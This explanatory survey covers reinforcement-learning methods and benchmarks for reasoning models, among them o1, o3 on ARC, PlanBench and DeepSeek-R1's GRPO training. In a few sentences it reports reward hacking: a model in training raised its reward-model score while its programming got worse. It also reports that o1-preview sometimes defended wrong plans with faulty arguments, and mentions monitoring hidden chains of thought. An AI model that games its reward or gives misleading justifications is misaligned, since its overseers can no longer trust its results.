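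The gains from reinforcement learning were modest. It raised the MATH score of the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, from 59.9% to 67.3%, but preference training had first lowered that score from 63.4%. The model's average score across all the tests except safety rose from 79.0 to 80.0. The Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 87.6% on GSM8K, so the extrapolation to 10¹⁶ parameters had been far too pessimistic. But reinforcement learning contributed little to that score, because Meta's own chat version of the same base model scored 83.4%.

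### What reinforcement learning seemed to add in March 2024

Researchers had tested this kind of reward months before it had a name. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm then most common in RLHF. Expert iteration collects a large batch of solutions before it retrains the model. PPO keeps updating the model on small batches of fresh rollouts, and maximizes the average over tokens of

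min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, the objective gives no further credit for making a good token more than 20% more likely in one round, which discourages sudden large changes. DeepSeek later trained R1 with a simplified relative of PPO called GRPO.

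The models were versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All of them first learned from the human solutions in GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with a single answer and the percentage solved at least once in 96 attempts.

| Training after the human solutions | 7B, single answer | 7B, 96 attempts | 13B, single answer | 13B, 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
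| None | 41 | 72 | 48 | 84 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 80 | 53 | 88 |
| PPO, reward for the right answer | 44 | 77 | 51 | 85 |
| PPO, reward for matching the steps of a reference solution | 43 | 71 | 50 | 81 |
| PPO, outcome reward model at the end | 46 | 79 | 51 | 83 |
| PPO, outcome reward model at every step | 46 | 76 | 51 | 83 |

Expert iteration performed best, although it was the simplest method, and it needed only two rounds. Rewards for individual steps did not help, although the work on process reward models had suggested they might. When Havrilla and colleagues skipped the human solutions and started from a prompt with two examples, PPO did slightly better on GSM8K, scoring 32% to expert iteration's 31% for the smaller model. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, expert iteration scored 58% and PPO 44%.

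The researchers concluded that the models explored very little. Their best evidence came from a 7B model trained on the human solutions for only half as long. It solved 36% of the problems with a single answer, 12 points fewer than the model after expert iteration. Given 96 attempts, however, it solved 76%, only 4 points fewer. Reinforcement learning had apparently mostly improved consistency on problems that a lightly trained model could already solve occasionally. The models also stopped improving after relatively few rollouts, about 60,000 for PPO, and changing the algorithm or using a more detailed reward made little difference. Other researchers would make the same sharpening argument about reasoning models in 2025.

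The runs without human solutions fit that conclusion less well. In those runs, PPO raised the share of problems that the 13B model solved at least once in repeated attempts from 27% to 83%, close to the 84% for the model trained on human solutions. Part of the increase may have come from the model learning to write answers in the expected form. Still, whether reinforcement learning seemed to expand the set of problems a model could solve depended heavily on which model was used for comparison.

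The experiment was also small. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, which leaves little room for abandoning one approach and trying another. The models had also seen little text that shows this process. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) points out that textbooks print finished proofs without the failed attempts behind them, and that language models before o1 wrote solutions about as long as human ones. If a model's sampled solutions rarely include failed attempts, training it on the correct ones will mostly produce more solutions without them.

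In October 2024, a month after o1 came out, Zhao, Dong and colleagues wrote in *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* that expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning, could teach models to recover from mistakes. But they maintained that the probability of error would still increase exponentially with the length of the reasoning, and they trained their models to say "I don't know" when a problem was too hard.

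Havrilla and colleagues were more hopeful, but they did not expect progress from running the same training for longer. Six months before o1, they wrote that better exploration was fundamental to progress in reasoning. The most promising examples they named ran the model inside a larger program. In Tree of Thoughts, for instance, the model proposes and rates partial solutions, and a conventional search algorithm decides which ones to extend.

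## OpenAI's o1 and the first outside tests, September to November 2024

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It also published test results for a stronger model, o1, which was not yet available, so outsiders could test only the two weaker models that autumn.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits the gains to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that trained the model to use its chain of thought. According to the company, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. This claim was surprising because, six months earlier, Havrilla and colleagues had found very little exploration in the models they trained with reinforcement learning.

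The announcement leaves out the model's size and architecture, the problems it was trained on, the reward and the algorithm. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought, apart from a few published examples, and gave users a summary instead. One reason was that OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation. It thought this required not training the model to follow its content policies there, which made the text unsuitable for users. The other reason was competitive advantage, which Willison (2024) interpreted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as stopping rivals from training on o1's reasoning. Developers still had to pay for the hidden tokens, which researchers could count but not read.

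### Accuracy against computation

The main evidence for a new way to improve models was a pair of graphs. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. In one graph, accuracy rises as OpenAI spends more computation on reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises as the model spends more on each answer. The computation axes are logarithmic and the points lie roughly on straight lines, so over the range shown

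accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(computation)

Every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points, b. Suppose b is 20 and a model solves 40% of the problems with 10,000 tokens each. It would then need 100,000 tokens per problem to reach 60% and a million to reach 80%. At o1-preview's launch price of $60 per million output tokens, each answer would cost $0.60 at 40% accuracy, $6 at 60% and $60 at 80%. The accuracy and token figures are invented, because OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it had used. The line must flatten before it reaches 100%.

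Romero (2024), in *OpenAI o1*, took the training graph to show the old method of pretraining on more data, but OpenAI wrote that it shows reinforcement learning. The difference matters because Havrilla and colleagues' models had stopped improving after relatively few rollouts, while o1 apparently kept improving as its training continued. It was still unknown whether this would hold at much larger scale.

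### The scores

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile among human competitors) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, majority of 64 answers | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

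GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer them, and o1 scored higher than the experts did. The company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. o1 improved on GPT-4o much more in physics than in biology. With one answer per question, it scored 92.8% to GPT-4o's 59.5% in physics, and 69.2% to 61.6% in biology. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

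The table shows that extra computation is not enough by itself. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only 4 points, leaving it far below o1's score with a single answer. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) compared o1 with several other ways of using test-time compute, such as having a model revise its own answer or picking the best of many attempts. o1 did better on most of the paper's tasks in mathematics, programming and commonsense reasoning.

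Choosing among many solutions still helped o1 on some problems. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. With a program choosing which solutions to submit, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. Random choice would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could evidently write more correct solutions than the program could pick out within the contest's limit.

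### A new paradigm, or a language model with more training

Noam Brown, who had worked on poker programs before he joined OpenAI, used games to explain the idea behind o1. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast recorded soon after the release, he recalled that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best humans when it had to move instantly. The tree search it ran in those 30 seconds did not work for poker, but Brown thought that o1's way of using extra time worked in many fields.

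Brown expected extra time to help most when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognize, as in a Sudoku puzzle. Thinking longer will not help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan find it. This fits o1's results, which improved more in mathematics than in writing. Brown called thinking time a "different dimension for scaling" that was still almost unused, and he concluded that the ceiling for AI was higher than many people believed. He also said that thinking for longer brings diminishing returns, as a logarithmic curve implies.

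Hunter Lightman, the lead researcher on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had doubted that a model trained to predict the next token would ever revise its own reasoning. He changed his mind when a model trained with the new method beat the team's specialized mathematics systems. When it got stuck, it wrote that it had gone wrong and looked for another approach. Brown said that the team had discussed how to produce this behavior, then simply let the model think for longer, and the behavior appeared. If so, the assumption behind LeCun's formula, that no later token repairs an earlier mistake, was wrong. In 2024, though, outsiders mostly had to rely on the researchers' own account.

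Their colleague Ilge Akkaya called o1 a paradigm shift and "fundamentally different from what we're used to with LLMs". Willison instead suggested thinking of the models as a specialized extension of chain-of-thought prompting. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Lambert guessed that o1 rated several candidates for each step. He considered it paradigm-shifting, but added that OpenAI was "still training a language model". Romero also welcomed a new paradigm, but complained that a model built to reason could still say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

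### Planning with familiar and unfamiliar words

Within a week of the release, Valmeekam and colleagues ran o1-preview on PlanBench, their set of planning problems. The main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. A disguised version changes the wording, so that "object b craves object c" means block B is on block C. To put C on B instead, the model must "feast" B from C (unstack it), "succumb" B (put it down), "attack" C (pick it up) and "overcome" C from B (stack it on B). Because o1 might have seen this disguise in training, the researchers also made a new one from random strings.

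The table gives results for prompts without a worked example. The DeepSeek-R1 figures come from the researchers' later leaderboard, PlanBench's *LLMs and Planning*.

| Problems | Best earlier language model | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 ordinary | 62.6% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 600 disguised with words | 0.8% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| 600 disguised with random strings | 0% | 37.3% | 25.8% |
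| 110 ordinary, needing 20 to 40 steps | not listed | 23.6% | 53.6% |

The scores on disguised problems matter most for the older critique. A model that only retrieved plans, as Kambhampati's group believed language models did, should have kept failing on them. Even telling GPT-4 how to translate the disguised terms back had raised its score only to 10%. But o1-preview scored 45 points lower when the vocabulary changed, so its performance still depended on wording.

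The researchers accepted that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". They described it as an approximate reasoner and its predecessors as approximate retrievers. They supposed it contained a language model, probably a modified GPT-4o, but did not consider the whole system to be one.

o1-preview did much worse on longer problems, and compounding errors alone can't explain the whole drop. If the short plans averaged eight steps and every step had the same independent chance of going wrong, its 97.8% success rate on them would mean one error in about 360 steps, and even 40-step plans would be right 89% of the time. It scored 23.6% on the longer problems. These have up to 20 blocks to keep track of, which probably makes each step harder. The preview also seemed to have a limit on its reasoning tokens, which Valmeekam and colleagues thought might have lowered its scores.

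They also made 100 of the short problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal, for example that C must be on D while D is on C. The preview recognized 27% of them as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19%, and wrote a full plan for the other 54%. Sometimes it defended a wrong plan, once by arguing that A counted as being on C because A was on B and B was on C. With random strings, it recognized 16% of the impossible problems and called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible.

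A problem cost about 42 cents with o1-preview and less than 1 cent with GPT-4o. o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary problem. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) later reported a case study in which other methods of using test-time compute did as well as o1 at the same price. At least for planning, this weakens the argument that o1's training gave it an advantage over every cheaper combination of a language model and a program.

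### Planning scores since then

The preview's scores soon became outdated. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) reported that the full o1 solved 88% of 50 Blocksworld problems that needed 16 to 18 steps, and all 50 after two rounds of feedback on its errors.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 much harder tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best conventional planner, limited to 30 minutes per task, solved 234. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231. Its chains of thought showed that it often recognized four of the domains anyway, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But retrieval doesn't easily explain its results in the four domains it never recognized,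 where it solved 134 tasks, only 7 fewer than with the ordinary names.

Models without long reasoning have improved much less on disguised problems. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, prompted to reason step by step, solved 92% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles but only 18% of disguised ones. Training on long chains of thought doesn't guarantee success. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 81% of the ordinary puzzles but only 8% of the disguised ones. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, did well on both versions, typically writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised puzzle.

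Large differences remain between recent models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of PlanBench's disguised problems without help, while GPT-5.4 solved only 33%, possibly because it did less reasoning at the settings used. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a different planning test written in Bangla, includes some impossible problems. GPT-6.1 Sol got 98.7% of all the answers right, so it can't have missed many of the impossible ones. No model that answered without reasoning scored above 30.9%.

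### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their Embers of Autoregression tests on o1-preview to find out whether training a model to reason removes its bias towards probable text. They treated o1 as a language model, as the title suggests. They reasoned that it had probably also been trained extensively on next-word prediction, and expected both kinds of training to affect its behavior.

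The biggest improvement was on rare versions of common tasks. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters. o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one. Scores this high can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also worse at decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places than one that uses the more common shift of 13, but only when the message was a less likely sentence.

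The probability of the answer affected o1-preview's performance in all four tasks that tested for this effect. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 but was still biased toward likely answers, with a gap of 45 points between the two extremes compared with GPT-4's 38.

McCoy and colleagues could see how many tokens the hidden reasoning used, which gave them another measure of difficulty. The preview used more tokens for unlikely answers on all four tasks, and far more for the rare acronyms than for the common ones, although it got nearly all of both right. The extra reasoning therefore seems to have compensated for some of the difficulty without removing it. The reasoning also made the tests expensive enough that the researchers left out the tasks with the most examples.

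They suggested two explanations. The model might be biased towards likely text as it writes each step, like any language model, or it might favor a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-sounding answer. They could not check either explanation without seeing the model's chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought is public, and *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes an example that fits the second explanation. R1 correctly decoded a message that was not in English, but repeatedly doubted its answer because it "does not make sense in English".

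## o3 and the claim that reasoning models search, December 2024

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced a stronger reasoning model, o3. Its most discussed result was on ARC, Chollet's set of unfamiliar puzzles. Chollet suspected that o3 searched for solutions much as AlphaZero searches for moves. Others thought it was a language model that wrote long chains of thought.

### The puzzles and the score

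Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models get the colors as digits. In this invented miniature, 0 is an empty cell:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
2 0 0     0 0 0    5 0 0     0 0 0    0 7 0     ? ? ?
0 0 3  →  0 0 0    0 0 0  →  5 0 0    4 0 0  →  ? ? ?
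0 0 0     2 0 3    6 0 0     6 0 0    0 8 0     ? ? ?
```

In Example 1, the colored cells might be falling or all moving to the bottom row. Example 2 rules out the second idea, because the 5 stops on top of the 6. So in the test grid, the 4 and the 8 end up in the bottom row, with the 7 directly above the 8. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives "objects fall down" as a typical rule for the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1.

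Two people who tried 100 of the harder puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*. On another 100 unpublished puzzles, GPT-4o scored 5% and o1-preview 18%. ARC Prize tested o3 on the same set as GPT-4o, at two levels of computation:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | First cost estimate per puzzle | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
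| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $20 | $200 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $3,400 | $20,000 to $30,000 |

The later estimates are higher because ARC Prize based them on the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive model, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. OpenAI had not released the actual costs.

The comparison with GPT-4o somewhat overstates o3's advantage, because OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of ARC Prize's 400 public training puzzles, while GPT-4o got only a prompt. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and OpenAI said it had not trained it directly on ARC. That model still scored 53% at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), although it may have seen some of the public puzzles on the web. So most of the gap between o3 and GPT-4o probably doesn't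 come from the training on ARC puzzles.

The benchmark was also easier to solve by search than Chollet had intended. In the 2020 competition, simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules solved a combined 49% of the private puzzles. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two reasoning steps, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

### Chollet's reading

Chollet wrote that o3 seemed to work by "natural language program search and execution within token space". A program in this sense is a description of steps for solving the puzzle. For the miniature above, one candidate is "move every colored cell to the bottom row". It fails on Example 2, so the model tries another, "move each colored cell down until something stops it", which fits both examples. To execute the program, the model writes out the resulting grid.

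This was close to the remedy Chollet had proposed in 2019, a search for a short program that fits the examples. He also guessed that o3's search resembled AlphaZero's, with an evaluator model to guide it, but said this was speculation. He could be wrong about the evaluator even if it is useful to think of chains of thought as programs.

Ryan Greenblatt's work on ARC earlier in 2024 was a clear case of explicit search, in which a program outside the model generates, scores and selects candidates. He had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. His software ran them on the example grids and sent the most promising failures back to the model to debug. This raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%. Chollet and colleagues estimated that such a method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. o3 passed 85% with 1,024 attempts, so its attempts must have been much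 better than GPT-4o's programs.

### Three possible mechanisms

**Tree search with an evaluator** works on partial solutions:

1. The language model proposes several possible next steps.
2. An evaluator estimates how likely each partial solution is to lead to a correct answer.
3. A separate program picks a promising partial solution, which may be one it left earlier, and asks the model to extend it.
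4. The program repeats this until it has a complete solution that scores well enough.

Xiang and colleagues tried this on one mathematics problem, scoring each partial solution by the share of 128 sampled continuations that reached the right answer. A single search tree used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and could take half an hour. This scoring requires the correct answer, so it can produce training data but cannot help solve a new problem. For a new problem, a trained evaluator would have to estimate the share, which is cheaper but less accurate.

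**Independent attempts with a vote** is majority voting, which OpenAI also used with o1. Voting needs no evaluator, although a scoring model could choose the answer instead.

A model can search implicitly within one long chain of thought by proposing an idea, checking it and going back if it fails. Reinforcement learning would teach the model to do this, so the verifier would be needed only in training.

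These mechanisms should leave different traces:

| Mechanism | Tokens | Waiting time | Text of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Far more than the final solution contains, since discarded branches also use tokens | Grows with the number of rounds, as branches can run in parallel | A clean path if only the winning branch is visible, or jumps between branches if all of it is |
| Independent attempts | Grow in proportion to the number of attempts | About that of the slowest attempt, if they run in parallel | Separate solutions that never refer to each other |
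| One long chain | Vary with difficulty, up to the model's length limit | Grows in proportion to the tokens | Mistakes, corrections and returns to earlier ideas |

A system can also combine the mechanisms. In the high-compute test, o3 made many attempts, so the dispute is about what happened within each attempt.

### What the token counts show

At first the cost seemed to support tree search. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Lambert started from a cost of about $5,000 per puzzle and o1's price of $60 per million tokens. That implies about 80 million tokens per answer, far too many for one chain of thought. But ARC Prize had also reported the total, 5.7 billion tokens for 100 puzzles with 1,024 attempts each:

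5,700,000,000 / (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 tokens per attempt

A chain of thought of 55,700 tokens is long but feasible. At o1's price, it would cost $3.34, so six attempts would cost $20 and 1,024 would cost about $3,400, the same as the first cost estimates. A small search tree could also fit into that many tokens, but the figures can be explained without one.

Both Lambert and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell understood o3 to make its attempts independently and then choose an answer by vote. If they were right, o3's score is more impressive than it may seem for a model given 1,024 attempts, because finding the right grid once by luck would not be enough. If a model gives the right grid 20% of the time and one particular wrong grid 30% of the time, the wrong grid will almost always win given enough attempts. So on most puzzles, the right grid must have been one of o3's most common answers.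 Going from six attempts to 1,024 added only 12 points, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from better individual attempts.

OpenAI's earlier graph of o1's accuracy against test-time compute had also encouraged talk of search, since a search program can use more compute by exploring more branches. In September, Lambert had written that o1 was "doing an online search for the user". He reversed this view in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), published shortly before o3 came out. He argued that the same kind of graph could be produced without search, by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy. This only works if every group covers the same problems, because harder problems tend to get longer answers. When ARC Prize tested the released o3, its longer answers were wrong more often.

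Lambert now placed the search in training, where reinforcement learning tries many ways of reasoning and keeps those that earn rewards. When his team ran Tülu 3's reinforcement learning for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought, although the reward measured only whether the final output was right. Lambert's view matches McAleese's description of o3 as just a language model.

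The evidence on speed is weaker. ARC Prize found that the released o-series models produced tokens at a fairly steady rate from one puzzle to the next, as a single chain of thought would, but a tree search of constant width might do so as well. ARC Prize also found it notable that o3 clearly scored above the roughly 30% where other single-chain systems had clustered. It suggested that OpenAI might use a more advanced form of sampling, and called this speculative too.

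### Putting a search inside the chain of thought

In January 2025, Xiang and colleagues described how a language model could learn to search without any outside program. They represent the exploration that textbooks leave out as a series of thoughts between the question and the solution:

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

Here q is the question, the z's are exploratory thoughts, the s's are the steps of the finished solution and a is the answer. The researchers called the z's the Meta Chain-of-Thought, or Meta-CoT, and proposed a way to generate the missing ones. Developers would run an explicit search on training problems, record the whole search in order, including the dead ends, and train the model to predict that text. Reinforcement learning would then improve the model's own search.

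Small experiments suggest that this can work. Researchers had trained transformers on transcripts of A*, a standard search algorithm, as it solved mazes. These models did better than ones trained only on the finished routes, and the gap widened as the mazes grew. Another group used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their 250-million-parameter model solved more problems when it could write more tokens, following the same logarithmic curve as o1. It initially solved 1% of the problems that no conventional search program in the comparison could solve, and up to 4% after further training on its own successes. But overall it only matched the kind of search it had learned from.

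Xiang and colleagues also compared chains of thought from several reasoning models. o1's chains jumped abruptly, returned to the same points and repeated themselves, much like the transcripts of their own tree searches. They suspected that OpenAI had used examples of search in training, but they did not claim that o1 ran a tree search when it answered. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, by contrast, solved the problem correctly in their example, then started again from scratch.

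Ordinary models can easily imitate such behavior when prompted. When the researchers told them to reflect and verify, about a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's solutions included an admission of a mistake or doubt, up from less than 0.5%. Accuracy did not consistently improve, and answers that followed a self-correction were more likely to be wrong. A "wait" in the chain of thought is therefore poor evidence of search unless it also helps the model reach the right answer.

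They thought reinforcement learning alone was unlikely to produce the ability with the models of the time, and cited Lambert's essay as an example of the opposite view. DeepSeek published its evidence on this question the same month.

### Whether a model that searches is still a language model

If a separate evaluator and search program run whenever o3 answers, there is a strong case for calling it something other than a language model, just as nobody would credit GPT-4o alone with Greenblatt's 43%. Mitchell took this side in a footnote to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, describing o3 as a system that included a language model. Even if the search happens within one chain of thought and o3 uses the same kind of network as base models, it arguably deserves its own category because it succeeded where scaling alone had failed. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up base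 models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the ARC score from simple prompting rose only from 0% to 5%.

The best reply is the maze experiment, in which transformers learned to search by ordinary next-token prediction on text that recorded a search. A language model can therefore learn to search, so finding that a system searches does not show that it is a different kind of system. If o3 writes its proposals, checks and backtracking as tokens from one network, as the token counts suggest, this reply seems right to the extent that "language model" means a kind of machine.

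Mitchell did not know whether Chollet or Lambert was right. She withdrew her first description of o3's method as "brute force" and preferred "heuristic search", because the model generates its candidates intelligently. She was more interested in whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles than in what to call its method. A model that understands falling objects should also solve a puzzle in which they fall sideways, or one that uses the same idea in another setting. A high ARC score would not show whether o3 has that understanding, and neither would knowing whether it uses tree search.

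### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The most direct test is to run a model without a separate search program. DeepSeek-R1 already runs this way, and DeepSeek reported that its attempts at tree search failed, but neither fact proves how OpenAI built o3. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the complete text of a few attempts with their token counts and timings, since there were no hidden branches if the text accounts for every token.

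Experiments on open models can also test whether a chain of thought works as a search. Researchers could delete the failed ideas from a half-finished chain and let the model continue. If the model uses its failures to guide the search, it should try the same ideas again and do worse. If the deletion makes no difference, the chain is closer to a series of independent attempts.

Comparisons at equal cost would show which kind of search is more useful. In DeepSeek's results for an early version of R1, which Xiang and colleagues discuss, one long chain did better than a vote over many attempts when the token budget was small, but the vote did better when the budget was large enough. Outside programs can still help newer reasoning models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set whose puzzles often combine several rules. The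 model scored 31% alone, at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% with a program from the company Poetiq that made it refine its solutions repeatedly, at $31 per puzzle.

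## DeepSeek-R1 and the published training method, January 2025

In January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3, DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, for anyone to download. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the training method, and Nature published a revised version of the paper that September. OpenAI's researchers had said that o1 learned to correct itself through reinforcement learning, but outsiders could not check this. DeepSeek's method was surprisingly simple, and outsiders could try it themselves.

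### R1-Zero

Developers normally fine-tune a base model on good answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explains that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may explore less.

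R1-Zero received each problem inside a short template that asked for reasoning and then an answer, with tags around each part. The template did not tell the model to reflect or to use any particular strategy. The reward came from two rules:

- **Accuracy:** a program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on a set of tests.
- **Format:** a program checked that the reasoning was inside its tags.

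DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also did not use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's attempts, because models in large-scale training learn to exploit such a judge. The paper shows this in another run, where the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming.

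### A group of eight attempts

The training algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts. GRPO then maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − βD

The first term is the same as in PPO, except that ρ compares the probabilities of a whole attempt instead of a single token. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest model so the model could change a lot over thousands of steps.

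GRPO differs from PPO mainly in how it computes the advantage A:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the earlier prime-number problem, two of the eight attempts were correct, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, ignoring the format reward. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The table shows the advantages for other numbers of correct attempts.

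| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO has no equivalent of the hints STaR used for questions the model had failed. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets a large advantage, so GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes.

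PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward an unfinished attempt will get. DeepSeek thought this prediction was especially hard for reasoning models, since the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average reward. In a test on MATH problems with a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well as GRPO, so R1-Zero's abilities probably don't depend on GRPO. Its main advantages were that it took less computation and was easier to set up.

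### Accuracy and length

Before training, the model solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems with a single answer. After training, its score was 71.0% according to the January paper and 77.9% according to the Nature version. With a majority vote over 64 answers, R1-Zero scored 86.7%, slightly above the 83.3% that OpenAI had reported for o1. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

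The average response also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither rule rewarded length. Accuracy therefore rose as answers got longer, whereas LeCun's formula predicts that accuracy falls with length if the error rate is fixed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that the training algorithm can cause some of the growth in answer length, so longer answers are not necessarily a sign of better reasoning. The version of GRPO they analyzed divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token of a wrong 4,000-token answer therefore gets only a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token answer. Training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer.

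When Liu and colleagues removed this division by length and the division by the standard deviation, a small model reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. The formula in DeepSeek's paper does not divide by length, so it isn't clear how much this affected R1-Zero. At step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and accuracy and length both jumped soon afterwards.

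### The "aha moment"

The best-known passage in DeepSeek's paper comes from a version of R1-Zero partway through training. The model has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. DeepSeek printed only the beginning of the second try, so readers can't tell whether starting over helped.

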